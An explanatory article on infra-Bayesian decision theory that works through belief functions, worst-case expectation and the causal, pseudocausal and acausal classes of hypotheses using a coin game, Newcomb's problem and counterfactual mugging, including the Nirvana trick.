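# Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses in infra-Bayesian decision theory

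## Policies, worst cases and belief functions

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical framework for agents that cannot fully describe the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to exact descriptions of the world and picks the plan with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An infra-Bayesian agent uses descriptions that specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. It judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across the possibilities left open.

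Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built the theory to study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. It is also relevant to puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent will do and sets up the situation based on that prediction. In the best known, Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box.

In some of the puzzles, the outcome depends only on the agent's actual behaviour, while in others it also depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never came about. Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis causal, pseudocausal or acausal according to how much it lets the outcome depend on such counterfactual behaviour, and this classification shows how widely the theory applies. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy first said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves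 all the paradoxes of this type, then a moment later narrowed the claim to a very large class of them.

The founding text of infra-Bayesianism is a sequence of posts from August 2020. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credit Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, with writing everything up and fleshing out the proofs. The main ingredient comes from imprecise probability, an older field in statistics and economics that uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use a single one. Kosoy told Filan that the chief novelty was combining it with reinforcement learning.

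The decision-theoretic part of the 2020 sequence is more dated than the rest. In *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, an April 2021 post, Appel says the earlier treatment has too much technical machinery and reconstructs the three classes more simply. Kosoy and Appel now recommend that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only plain sets of probability distributions until its fifth part, where it introduces predictors.

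### A coin and two answers

A small game from the 2020 introduction is enough to define the terms. Somebody flips a fair coin. The agent sees the result, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The game tree branches on the coin flip and then on the agent's answer, giving four paths that each end in a reward.

A *history* is the record of observations and actions up to some point, such as "the coin showed heads, the agent said 'tails', the reward was 1". A *policy* is a deterministic rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. This game has four policies, because there are two possible answers to each side of the coin. If the coin had heads on both sides, the agent would never see tails, but its policy would still include an answer to tails, which matters if a predictor responds to that answer.

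A *partial policy* specifies what to do in some situations but not others. For example, "say 'tails' after heads" doesn't specify what to do after the coin lands tails. A *stub* is a partial policy that specifies nothing after some finite time.

An *environment* is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation from the past history and the latest action only. (The reward counts as an observation here.) Diffractor and Vanessa set up two of them for the coin game:

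- In COPY the reward is 1 if the agent's word matches the coin and 0 if it does not.
- In REVERSE HEADS the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says. After heads it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Suppose the game also includes a predictor who knows the agent's policy. If the coin lands heads, the reward is 0.5 whatever the agent says. If it lands tails, the reward is 1 if the agent *would have said* "tails" after seeing heads, and 0 otherwise. When the coin lands tails, an agent that always says "tails" and an agent that matches the coin both see tails and say "tails", but the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. No environment as defined above can produce this difference, because the history and the action are the same for both agents. The rule is a *policy-dependent environment*, meaning that its observation probabilities may also depend on the agent's whole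 policy. Averaged over the coin, always saying "tails" earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and matching earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

The fifth part of Gelb's sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, defines a Newcomb-like problem as a map together with a score for each finished history. The map takes a policy and the observations so far and returns a distribution over the next observation. Actions are not a separate input, because the policy and the observations already determine them.

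Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies because an agent that randomises in its head would need a supply of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with, and they do not want to assume one. Instead, they model a coin toss as an action, "consult the random number generator", and make the generator part of the environment, where it may be biased or missing. They also have a technical reason, which is that Nirvana, an imaginary infinite reward used later to turn predictors into ordinary environments, does not work with randomised policies.

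### Sets with no probabilities over them

A Bayesian agent does well when one of its exact hypotheses is true. Kosoy told Filan that none of them will be true for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent and is more complicated than anything the agent can compute with. Learning theorists call this non-realizability, and Kosoy sees Newcomb-like puzzles as one instance of it. Predictors are an acute case. If the agent could predict the predictor, it could do the opposite of what the predictor expected, so an agent whose surroundings contain a good predictor of it cannot have an exact description of those surroundings among its hypotheses.

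The agent can still hope to know some *property* of the world. For example, the world might be an infinite string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate. The hypothesis that expresses this property is the set of all probability distributions that assign probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0.

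A Bayesian will want to average over that set. But an average of distributions is just one more distribution, and it fixes definite probabilities for the odd places too. Suppose the agent averages in such a way that each odd bit comes out as a fair coin flip. It is now certain that ones will fill half of the odd places in the long run, which it had no reason whatever to believe. Other ways of averaging bring in other unfounded certainties. Kosoy's diagnosis is that Bayesian agents hold a dogma, with probability one, that the world has low computational complexity, because every distribution they can work with does. So she leaves the set as it is, with no probabilities over its members. (The sets are closed and convex, meaning that they contain their limit points and all mixtures of their members. Adding mixtures does no harm, since a mixture of two distributions never has a lower expected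 utility than the worse of the two.)

The agent has no probabilities over the set, so it cannot average a plan's expected utility across the distributions in it. Kosoy and Appel instead score a plan by its minimum expected utility over the set. If the true distribution lies in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least this score. Scoring plans by their best case would not give this guarantee.

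### The worst case in numbers

Write π for a policy, U for the utility of each history, and Θ(π) for the set of possibilities that a hypothesis leaves open when the agent follows π. Each possibility is a pair (m, b), which Kosoy and Appel call an *a-measure*. Here m is a measure over histories, that is, an assignment of non-negative weights that need not add up to 1, and b is an amount of guaranteed utility, never negative. The value of the policy is its *worst-case expectation*:

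E(π) = min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of [ m(U) + b ]

where m(U) is the sum, over all histories, of the weight of the history times its utility. When m is an ordinary probability distribution and b is zero, m(U) + b is plain expected utility. The agent then picks the policy whose worst case is highest. (Gelb counts losses in place of utilities, so in her version the worst case is a maximum and the agent makes it as small as it can.)

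Suppose the agent knows that it is in COPY or in REVERSE HEADS and has nothing further to go on. If it always says "tails", the set Θ(π) has two members, both with b = 0. Under COPY, the history "heads, 'tails', reward 0" has probability 0.5 and "tails, 'tails', reward 1" has probability 0.5, for an expected utility of 0.5. Under REVERSE HEADS the same two courses of play carry rewards of 1 and 0.5, which makes 0.75. The minimum is 0.5. The other three policies go the same way:

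| Says after heads / after tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" / "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" / "tails" (matches the coin) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" / "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" / "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, always saying "tails" wins. A Bayesian who assigns probability p to COPY would compare 0.75 − 0.25p for always saying "tails" with 0.25 + 0.75p for matching the coin, and would prefer matching only if p were above one half. If the agent has no grounds for any particular p, the Bayesian answer depends on an arbitrary choice of p.

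The minimum ranges over *expected* values, not single outcomes. An agent who always says "tails" can get nothing if the game is COPY and the coin shows heads, but the policy still scores 0.5. The agent averages over chance events with known odds and assumes the worst only where there are no odds.

Kosoy and Appel picture the minimum as the move of an adversary they call Murphy. The agent announces a policy, and Murphy picks the possibility that is worst for the agent under that policy. Murphy is a way of describing the "min" in the formula and doesn't imply that the agent has a real opponent.

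Planning for the worst case need not make the agent paranoid about disasters such as a meteor strike, because the agent holds many hypotheses, each a set of its own, and spreads an ordinary Bayesian prior over them. A policy's overall score is the sum of its worst-case scores under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.95 to the coin game above and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, whatever the agent does. The worst case under the second hypothesis is 0 for every policy, so "always tails" scores 0.475 and matching the coin scores 0.2375, which leaves their order unchanged. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on how policies compare.

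This resolves the worry about the meteor, but not every worry like it. There could be a hypothesis under which the agent can make the worst case less bad at some sacrifice, for example by burning fuel that an enemy might otherwise use. Such a hypothesis would affect the decision in proportion to its prior weight.

### What b records

So far b has been zero. It earns its place once the agent has seen something and has to update.

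If the coin lands heads, the naive update discards the tails branch in both environments. In COPY, saying "heads" is then worth 1 and saying "tails" is worth 0. In REVERSE HEADS, these values are swapped. Both words have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Before the flip, the agent preferred saying "tails" after heads, because that was part of a plan worth 0.5, while saying "heads" was part of a plan worth 0.25.

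With a small change in the payoffs, the agent is no longer indifferent and abandons its best plan. Suppose REVERSE HEADS gives 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads. The best plan is still "always tails", which scores 0.5, against 0.3 for matching the coin. But after a naive update on heads, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent says "heads".

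The trouble is that the tails branch was doing some work. An agent that says "tails" to a tails collects a good deal there if the game is COPY and less if it is REVERSE HEADS, and this is what made COPY the safer place to take a loss. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore carry that part of the expected utility along as b. Back in the original game, the update on heads goes like this for an agent that would have said "tails" to a tails:

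- COPY becomes a measure with total weight 0.5 on the heads branch, and b = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- REVERSE HEADS becomes a measure with total weight 0.5 on the heads branch, and b = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. The agent therefore says "tails", as planned, and both worst cases agree with the table. The second term in each sum is b, the expected utility from the branches that did not happen.

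The weights on the heads branch stay at 0.5 rather than being rescaled to 1, because their size reflects the probability each environment gave to what the agent saw. If one environment had given heads a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01, rescaling both weights to 1 would have erased that difference.

The case for keeping to the earlier plan is that the worst-case guarantee of 0.5 belonged to the whole plan, so an agent that predictably abandons the plan halfway never had that guarantee. Bayes' rule can be defended similarly, as the way of updating that makes a Bayesian's later choices fit the earlier plan. One could still object that the coin has landed, the tails branch is gone, and an agent who now switches to "heads" is simply better informed. Whether the defence should persuade an agent who has already seen the coin is a harder question, which counterfactual mugging raises with money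 at stake.

### Why the input is a whole policy

A *belief function*, written Θ, is a map from each policy to a set of a-measures over the histories that the policy can produce. It is the infra-Bayesian form of a hypothesis. (In the 2020 version Θ takes partial policies as well, and it has to meet a list of regularity conditions. Its values on complete policies determine all the others, and so the 2021 version keeps only those.)

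The table shows why a belief function must take policies rather than actions as its input, even when there is no predictor. Suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent would answer tails with "tails", its better reply to heads is "tails", which has a worst case of 0.5, against 0.25 for "heads". If it would answer tails with "heads", its better reply to heads is "heads", which has a worst case of 0.25, against 0 for "tails". The value of replying "tails" to heads is therefore undefined until the agent's reply to tails is also fixed.

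The adversary's choice also depends on the agent's whole policy, even though each environment responds only to actions. COPY is the worst case for an agent that always says "tails", and REVERSE HEADS is the worst case for one that matches the coin. Diffractor and Vanessa point to this dependence as a way for a policy to make a difference without any action causing it, and the Nirvana trick relies on it.

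Even if every possibility comes from an environment, a set of environments can't replace the belief function Θ as the hypothesis, because two different sets can amount to the same hypothesis. For example, an agent might have two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible outcomes, also 0 and 1. One set contains an environment where the outcome equals the action and another where it is the opposite. A second set contains an environment where the outcome is always 0 and another where it is always 1. Under either set, both outcomes are possible whichever action the agent takes, and nothing more follows. The worst cases are therefore identical, so the difference between the sets can never affect the agent's choice. Diffractor and Vanessa treat the belief function as more fundamental because it is the same for both sets.

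Belief functions are more general than sets of environments, because every set of environments yields a belief function but some belief functions come from no set of ordinary environments. The three classes sort belief functions by how far they depart from those that ordinary environments yield. A *causal* belief function is one that a set of ordinary environments could have produced, so each possibility responds to what the agent does and to nothing else about its policy. In a *pseudocausal* one, the policy can also matter by making a course of events contradictory if the agent would not act as that course of events requires. In an *acausal* one, outcomes can depend on the policy in any way, even through the agent's choice in a situation that has no chance of arising.

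## Newcomb's problem with a closed box, and what counts as causal

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take just the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor is never wrong. The puzzle is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

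| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more in either column. The argument for one-boxing is that only two of the four cells can happen, so one-boxers leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its action brings about, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box, so it two-boxes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory one-boxes because it treats its own choice as evidence about the box.

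An infra-Bayesian agent could do either, depending on the belief function it uses to describe the story. The obvious belief function for a perfect predictor is causal and leads to one-boxing, but another causal belief function for the same story leads to two-boxing. ("Causal" here is the name of a class of belief functions and doesn't refer to causal decision theory.)

### The story as a belief function

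The agent makes one decision and learns nothing about the closed box before making it, so it has only two policies. A history consists of the action followed by the money received. Since the predictor is never wrong, each policy has one possible result:

- Θ(one-box) contains the a-measure with weight 1 on "one-box, $1,000,000" and b = 0.
- Θ(two-box) contains the a-measure with weight 1 on "two-box, $1,000" and b = 0.

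(The 2020 definition also pads each set with a-measures that can never lower the minimum. They don't affect the agent's choice, so the sets here omit them.)

The payouts $0 and $1,001,000 do not appear, because each would require the predictor to be wrong. Each set has only one member, so Murphy has nothing to choose, and the worst case is $1 million for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. If utility is proportional to money, the agent one-boxes.

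### The test for being causal

Kosoy and Appel's formal condition determines whether this belief function is causal, though it may seem that it can't be, because the predictor looked at the agent's policy. The condition uses an *outcome function*, which picks one a-measure for every partial policy, including complete policies, so that the picks agree with each other.

Suppose one partial policy extends another, so that it gives the same actions as the shorter one and also covers further situations. *Projection* cuts each history of the longer policy back to the point where the shorter policy stops specifying actions, adds together the weights of any histories that have become identical, and leaves b unchanged. Agreement requires that the a-measure picked for the longer policy project to the a-measure picked for the shorter one.

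A belief function Θ is causal if, for every partial policy p and every a-measure M in Θ(p), there is an outcome function f such that:

- f(p) = M, and
- f(q) is in Θ(q) for every partial policy q.

This means Murphy cannot have a possibility available against only one policy. If he can use M against p, he must also have a response in Θ to every other policy, and all his responses must be consistent with one another.

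The closed-box problem has three partial policies: one-box, two-box and the empty policy, which specifies nothing. The empty policy produces only the empty history, so projecting an a-measure onto it leaves only the total weight and b. The a-measures for one-boxing and two-boxing both have total weight 1 and b = 0, so their projections are the same. A single outcome function therefore covers all three partial policies, and Θ is causal.

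The test does exclude some predictors, such as the one in the coin game whose reward after tails depends on what the agent would have said to heads. The partial policy "say 'tails' after tails" leaves the reply to heads open. Always saying "tails" and matching the coin both extend it, but they earn different rewards after tails, so their a-measures project to different results on the partial policy. An outcome function can assign only one a-measure to that partial policy, so no outcome function exists and the belief function is not causal.

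### From outcome functions to environments

An outcome function contains the same information as an environment, apart from the weight and the constant b. To find the probability of the next observation after a history and an action, we take any partial policy that leads through that history and then takes that action. In the policy's a-measure, we divide the weight of the history continued by that observation by the total weight of all the history's continuations. Every such partial policy gives the same number because the picks agree under projection. If the history has probability zero, the division is undefined, and any probabilities will do.

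Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 1, from the belief functions part of the 2020 sequence, extends this to whole sets using *weighted environments*. A weighted environment consists of an environment e, a weight λ ≥ 0, and an amount b of guaranteed utility. Running a policy in it gives an a-measure whose weights are λ times the probabilities that e produces under that policy, with the same b.

Suppose Θ is causal and each of its sets is non-empty, closed and convex. Let S be the set of all weighted environments that give a result within Θ for every partial policy. The proposition is that S is also non-empty, closed and convex, and that running the policies in S gives back exactly Θ. An agent with a causal belief function can therefore express its beliefs, without loss, as uncertainty about which environment in a set it is in.

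Converting a set of environments to a belief function and back can make the set larger. In the earlier game with two actions and two outcomes, if the set starts with the environments where the outcome copies or reverses the action, the conversion adds the two where the outcome is fixed. Kosoy and Appel call such additions chameleon environments, because they match one member of the original set under one policy and a different member under another. Adding them never changes a worst case.

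For the closed box, the recovered set contains one environment, here called PAYOUT, which pays $1 million after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing. Gelb starts from a more elaborate model, in which the predictor's guess is an explicit part of the state, and finds that it is equivalent to PAYOUT, an ordinary environment.

### Observations and physical causes

PAYOUT specifies the right payouts but not how they come about. In the story, the predictor filled the box before the agent chose, but PAYOUT would fit equally well if a cashier watched the agent choose and then put the money in. A follower of causal decision theory would two-box in the story and one-box in front of the cashier. An infra-Bayesian agent that uses PAYOUT treats the two cases the same, because the same observations follow the same actions in both.

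A causal belief function is therefore one in which observations depend on past observations and actions in the way an environment allows, whatever physically produces them. The closed-box problem is causal because the agent learns what the box contains only after acting. By then, the action has revealed everything the predictor used about the policy. If the boxes were transparent, the agent would see the contents before acting, and PAYOUT would no longer describe the game.

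Predictors that sometimes err can also fit into an ordinary environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed a small infra-Bayesian agent and gave it a version with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor is right with probability α, between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing is then worth 10α on average, and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal at α = 0.55, and the agent chose the better option on each side of that point. (With Newcomb's original sums, the break-even accuracy is only 0.5005.)

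The experiment tests the program more than the theory, because the agent had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and only had to compute each policy's expected value. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while an evidential agent one-boxes without an accurate model of the causal structure. The closed-box problem alone can't support that claim, since an evidential agent that trusts the predictor computes the same expected values. Any advantage over evidential decision theory has to appear in other problems, such as counterfactual mugging.

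### A causal hypothesis that leads to two-boxing

Now suppose the agent reasons that the box is already full or already empty, and that it doesn't know which. This gives a hypothesis with two environments:

- In FULL, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.
- In EMPTY, one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

The belief function is causal because it comes from a set of ordinary environments. The worst case for both policies is EMPTY, where one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent two-boxes.

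Under this hypothesis, the agent would take both boxes even if it weren't pessimistic. If it assigned any probability q to FULL, one-boxing would be worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing would be worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. An agent that assumed the best case would also take both boxes. The hypothesis expresses the usual argument for two-boxing as a belief function.

FULL-or-EMPTY leaves out the predictor's accuracy, so it allows a one-boxer to find the box empty, which cannot happen in the story. It also allows both outcomes that can happen, a one-boxer's million under FULL and a two-boxer's $1,000 under EMPTY. The recovered set from Proposition 1 contains PAYOUT as a chameleon environment, since PAYOUT matches FULL after one-boxing and EMPTY after two-boxing. The agent still two-boxes because Murphy can choose EMPTY instead of PAYOUT.

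Both hypotheses therefore give true guarantees. The best guarantee under FULL-or-EMPTY is $1,000, from two-boxing, while the best under PAYOUT is $1 million, from one-boxing. This gives an agent that trusts the predictor a good reason to use PAYOUT. It may not persuade a committed two-boxer, who already accepts that one-boxers end up richer but denies that this is a reason to one-box.

An agent can also hold both hypotheses, with prior probability w on PAYOUT and 1 − w on FULL-or-EMPTY. One-boxing then scores $1,000,000w, because its worst case under FULL-or-EMPTY is zero. Two-boxing scores $1,000 overall, because it scores $1,000 under each hypothesis. The agent therefore one-boxes whenever w, its prior probability that the predictor works as described, is greater than 0.001.

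This calculation assumes that PAYOUT is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel admit that analysing these problems by assuming the right hypothesis from the start is a kind of cheating, and they are more interested in whether an agent could learn it by facing the problem repeatedly. Gelb partly answers this question for a repeated Newcomb's problem. If the agent's hypotheses include her model of the predictor, it must come to one-box to have low *regret*, meaning that its losses end up close to those of the best policy for that model. The result does not explain how an agent would come to have such a hypothesis.

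### The same story outside the causal class

PAYOUT and FULL-or-EMPTY are both causal, so we cannot predict what the agent will do just from knowing that a belief function is causal. The story does not determine the class either, because it can be encoded in different ways. In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the closed box falls outside the causal class because the agent may choose at random.

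In this model, a policy is a probability p of one-boxing, and a perfect predictor predicts one-boxing with the same probability p. If the predictor's random draw is independent of the agent's, an agent with p = 1 always finds the box full after one-boxing, but an agent with p = 0.5 finds it full only half the time after the same action. An environment must assign a single probability to the box being full after one-boxing, so no environment fits both agents.

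Kosoy and Appel avoid this by counting randomising as an action. The agent then has a third option, "let the device decide". If the agent takes that option and the device is fair, the environment gives each of the four payouts in the table a probability of one quarter. One environment now covers all three options, and the belief function is causal again.

### Why the 2020 sequence lists Newcomb as pseudocausal

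In the 2020 sequence, Appel lists Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging as pseudocausal. A belief function is pseudocausal if it does not involve Nirvana, the imaginary infinite reward, and if any outcome possible under one policy is also possible under every other policy that could produce all of that outcome's histories. Newcomb's problem can also be causal, because every causal belief function without Nirvana is pseudocausal.

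To prove this, suppose a causal belief function Θ allows some a-measure under policy π, and a second policy π′ could produce every history to which that a-measure gives weight. Since Θ is causal, the a-measure comes from a weighted environment whose result under each policy lies in Θ for that policy. The two policies differ only in situations that have no chance of arising in that environment, so π′ produces the same a-measure there, which must therefore lie in Θ(π′).

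The belief function that PAYOUT produces trivially satisfies the pseudocausal condition. A two-boxer cannot produce the history "one-box, $1,000,000", and a one-boxer cannot produce "two-box, $1,000", so the condition never requires either set to include the other's outcome.

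## Counterfactual mugging, and how the Nirvana trick works

The closed-box version of Newcomb's problem fits into an ordinary environment because the agent's action reveals everything the predictor used. In *counterfactual mugging*, the predictor uses something that the agent may never reveal. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is honest and never wrong.

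Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with heads and tails swapped. In his version, the coin has already landed against the agent when the predictor appears, and paying would change nothing except that the agent loses $100. Refusing then looks like the obvious choice. Causal decision theory recommends it because paying causes only that loss. Evidential decision theory also recommends it because, once the agent has seen heads, its decision to pay is not evidence of a better outcome.

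*Updateless decision theory* gives the opposite answer. An agent that follows it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility before it observes anything, and then sticks to it. A policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 per game, while a policy of refusing gains nothing, so the updateless agent pays.

### The belief function

The agent makes only one decision, its reply to heads, so it has two policies. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns this together with what it receives, and the game ends. (Kosoy and Appel begin every history with an action, so strictly speaking there is also a dummy opening move. It makes no difference to the argument.)

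- Θ(pay) contains the a-measure with weight 0.5 on "heads, pay, −$100", weight 0.5 on "tails, $10,000", and b = 0.
- Θ(refuse) contains the a-measure with weight 0.5 on "heads, refuse, $0", weight 0.5 on "tails, $0", and b = 0.

Murphy has no choice to make, since each set has one member. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. (The theory puts utilities between 0 and 1. If −$100 counts as 0 and $10,000 as 1, paying is worth 0.5 and refusing about 0.01, and the ranking stays the same.)

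An agent with this belief function therefore pays, even without the Nirvana trick. But Θ doesn't supply a set of environments that the agent could believe it is in. Kosoy and Appel wanted such a set because reinforcement learning deals with environments.

### Why no environment fits

One partial policy leaves the reply to heads open, so paying and refusing both extend it. It has three possible histories: "tails, $10,000", "tails, $0" and "heads", where the policy stops.

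The payer's a-measure projects to weight 0.5 on "heads" and 0.5 on "tails, $10,000". The refuser's projects to weight 0.5 on "heads" and 0.5 on "tails, $0". An outcome function would have to assign the silent policy a single a-measure that agrees with both projections, which is impossible. Θ therefore fails the causal condition.

The obstacle is the same as in the coin game with a predictor. When the coin lands tails, an agent that would pay and one that would refuse have the same history, so no environment can give them different rewards.

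### The pseudocausal condition

Θ does meet the weaker pseudocausal condition, which came up briefly with Newcomb's problem. In symbols, the condition on a Nirvana-free Θ is that, for all policies π and π′, partial ones included:

- whenever (m, b) is in Θ(π), and π′ can produce every history to which m gives weight, (m, b) is also in Θ(π′).

This restricts Murphy less than the causal condition does. He must keep a possibility available only against policies that would follow it exactly. If a policy would depart from it at a point that has nonzero probability, he may withdraw it and use an unrelated one.

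In counterfactual mugging, the payer's a-measure gives weight to "heads, pay, −$100" and the refuser's gives weight to "heads, refuse, $0". Neither policy can produce the other's outcome. The silent policy stops at "heads", where both complete policies continue. The condition therefore never requires one policy's set to include another's outcome.

Only the heads branch distinguishes a payer from a refuser, even though the puzzle is about what happens on tails. The two can have the same history on tails, but their outcome distributions differ as long as heads has some chance of coming up. If the coin could only land tails, the refuser's whole outcome would be "tails, $0". A payer could produce that history too, so the condition would require Θ(pay) to include that outcome. The same kind of failure occurs with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor.

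### Hard-coding the policies

Diffractor and Vanessa build their set of environments from the policy-dependent environment that describes the game. Where its probabilities depend on the agent's policy, they fill in a fixed guess, which is the *hard-coded policy*. Once the guess is fixed, only the history and the action can vary, so the result is an ordinary environment. They do this for every deterministic policy. Counterfactual mugging has two, which gives two environments:

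- In EXPECT-PAY, the predictor has guessed that the agent would pay, so tails brings $10,000.
- In EXPECT-REFUSE, the predictor has guessed that the agent would refuse, so tails brings nothing.

This alone gives the wrong answer. In EXPECT-PAY, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $5,000. In EXPECT-REFUSE, paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $0. Refusing is $50 better in both environments, so the agent refuses, just as it took both boxes when it was unsure whether the closed box was full or empty. This happens because the set of environments still allows the agent to refuse in EXPECT-PAY and pay in EXPECT-REFUSE, where the guess is wrong, even though the rules of the game exclude both cases.

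Diffractor and Vanessa remove these pairings by adding one rule. If the agent takes an action that contradicts the hard-coded policy, the next observation is Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Nirvana therefore occurs in EXPECT-PAY if the agent refuses on heads, and in EXPECT-REFUSE if it pays on heads. Both are still ordinary environments, because Nirvana depends only on the history and the latest action.

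| | EXPECT-PAY | EXPECT-REFUSE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | ∞ | $4,950 |
| Refuse | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

A wrong guess is revealed only if the coin lands heads, but a half chance of an infinite reward still has infinite expected value. Murphy wants the lowest value in each row, so he always picks the environment whose guess matches the agent's policy. The agent therefore compares $4,950 for paying with $0 for refusing, and it pays.

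Neither environment in the set has access to the agent's policy. The policy matters only because Murphy chooses between them after the agent has announced it. By avoiding Nirvana, he effectively acts as a perfect predictor.

The agent neither expects nor tries to reach Nirvana, because Murphy can always avoid it as long as the set includes an environment for every policy. Without EXPECT-REFUSE, refusing would score infinity, and the agent would refuse in pursuit of a reward it would never receive. Kosoy and Appel rule this out by requiring every hypothesis to include, for each policy, at least one possibility that gives Nirvana no weight.

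Any reward above $9,900 would deter Murphy in this game. Gelb's model in effect values a contradiction at $10,000, the best outcome in the game, which is just enough. The less likely the agent is to be asked for money, the larger a finite reward has to be, whereas an infinite reward works whenever there is any chance of being asked.

The table also shows why the trick needs deterministic policies. An agent that pays with probability 0.9 has some chance of contradicting either guess, so both environments have infinite expected value for it, and randomising looks better than always paying. Hard-coding the probability 0.9 as a third guess would not fix this. Neither action contradicts that guess, so Murphy could use it against an agent that always pays or always refuses, without any risk of Nirvana.

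### After the coin has landed

The table scores policies before the toss, but the agent in Nesov's story has already seen the coin land against it. When an infra-Bayesian agent sees heads, it updates as in the coin game and keeps the expected utility from tails as b, which is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 in EXPECT-PAY and 0 in EXPECT-REFUSE.

Paying is now worth 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950 in EXPECT-PAY and infinity in EXPECT-REFUSE. Refusing is worth infinity in EXPECT-PAY and $0 in EXPECT-REFUSE. These four values are the same as before the toss, so the agent still pays.

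Kosoy and Appel prove that this agreement, which they call *dynamic consistency*, holds in general. If an agent updates on some history and one way of continuing then scores higher than another, the complete policy that includes the higher-scoring continuation also scored higher at the start.

This calculation also distinguishes the theory from evidential decision theory. The two behave alike in Newcomb's problem with a closed box, because an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions zero probability also ignores the mismatched pairings. In counterfactual mugging, however, an evidential agent that has seen heads drops the tails branch, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. The theories differ here because of b, and an evidential agent that also carried the $5,000 along would pay.

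Whether it is *right* to pay is a separate question. Someone who heard the rules before the toss would have good reason to spend anything less than $4,950 on a device that forced them to pay on heads. Someone who expected to play a hundred times could expect to finish $495,000 ahead by always paying on heads. Neither argument has much force for a person who first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads and who will never play again. That person can agree that paying was the better policy and still prefer to keep the $100. The infra-Bayesian calculation gives them no new reason to pay, since the $5,000 in b is the money they think no longer counts. The theory takes the standpoint from before the toss as given and shows how an agent can update and still act from that standpoint.

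### Nirvana injection

Hard-coding starts from a description of the predictor. Kosoy and Appel also use a map called *Nirvana injection*, which adds Nirvana directly to a belief function without requiring knowledge of the mechanism behind it.

Injection goes the opposite way from projection. It takes an a-measure for a partial policy and turns it into one for a policy that extends it:

- If a history is also complete under the longer policy, it stays as it is.
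- If the longer policy specifies an action after that history, injection adds the action and then Nirvana.

Each history keeps its weight, and b stays the same.

For the partial policy that specifies no action after "heads", the set Θ contains the two projections worked out earlier and their mixtures. Each projection puts 0.5 on "heads" and the other 0.5 on either "tails, $10,000" or "tails, $0". The paying policy extends this partial policy by specifying an action after "heads", so injection turns "heads" into "heads, pay, Nirvana" and leaves the tails histories unchanged.

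To get the new set for a policy, Kosoy and Appel collect everything injected from the partial policies that it extends, together with its own original a-measures. They then add mixtures and limit points. Apart from the mixtures, the new set for paying has three members:

- the original a-measure, with 0.5 on "heads, pay, −$100" and 0.5 on "tails, $10,000"
- an a-measure with 0.5 on "heads, pay, Nirvana" and 0.5 on "tails, $10,000"
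- an a-measure with 0.5 on "heads, pay, Nirvana" and 0.5 on "tails, $0"

The last of these is what a payer gets in EXPECT-REFUSE. The one before it comes from neither hard-coded environment, but Murphy never picks it because it is worth infinity. The worst case for paying is still $4,950. The new set for refusing has the same structure, and its worst case is still $0.

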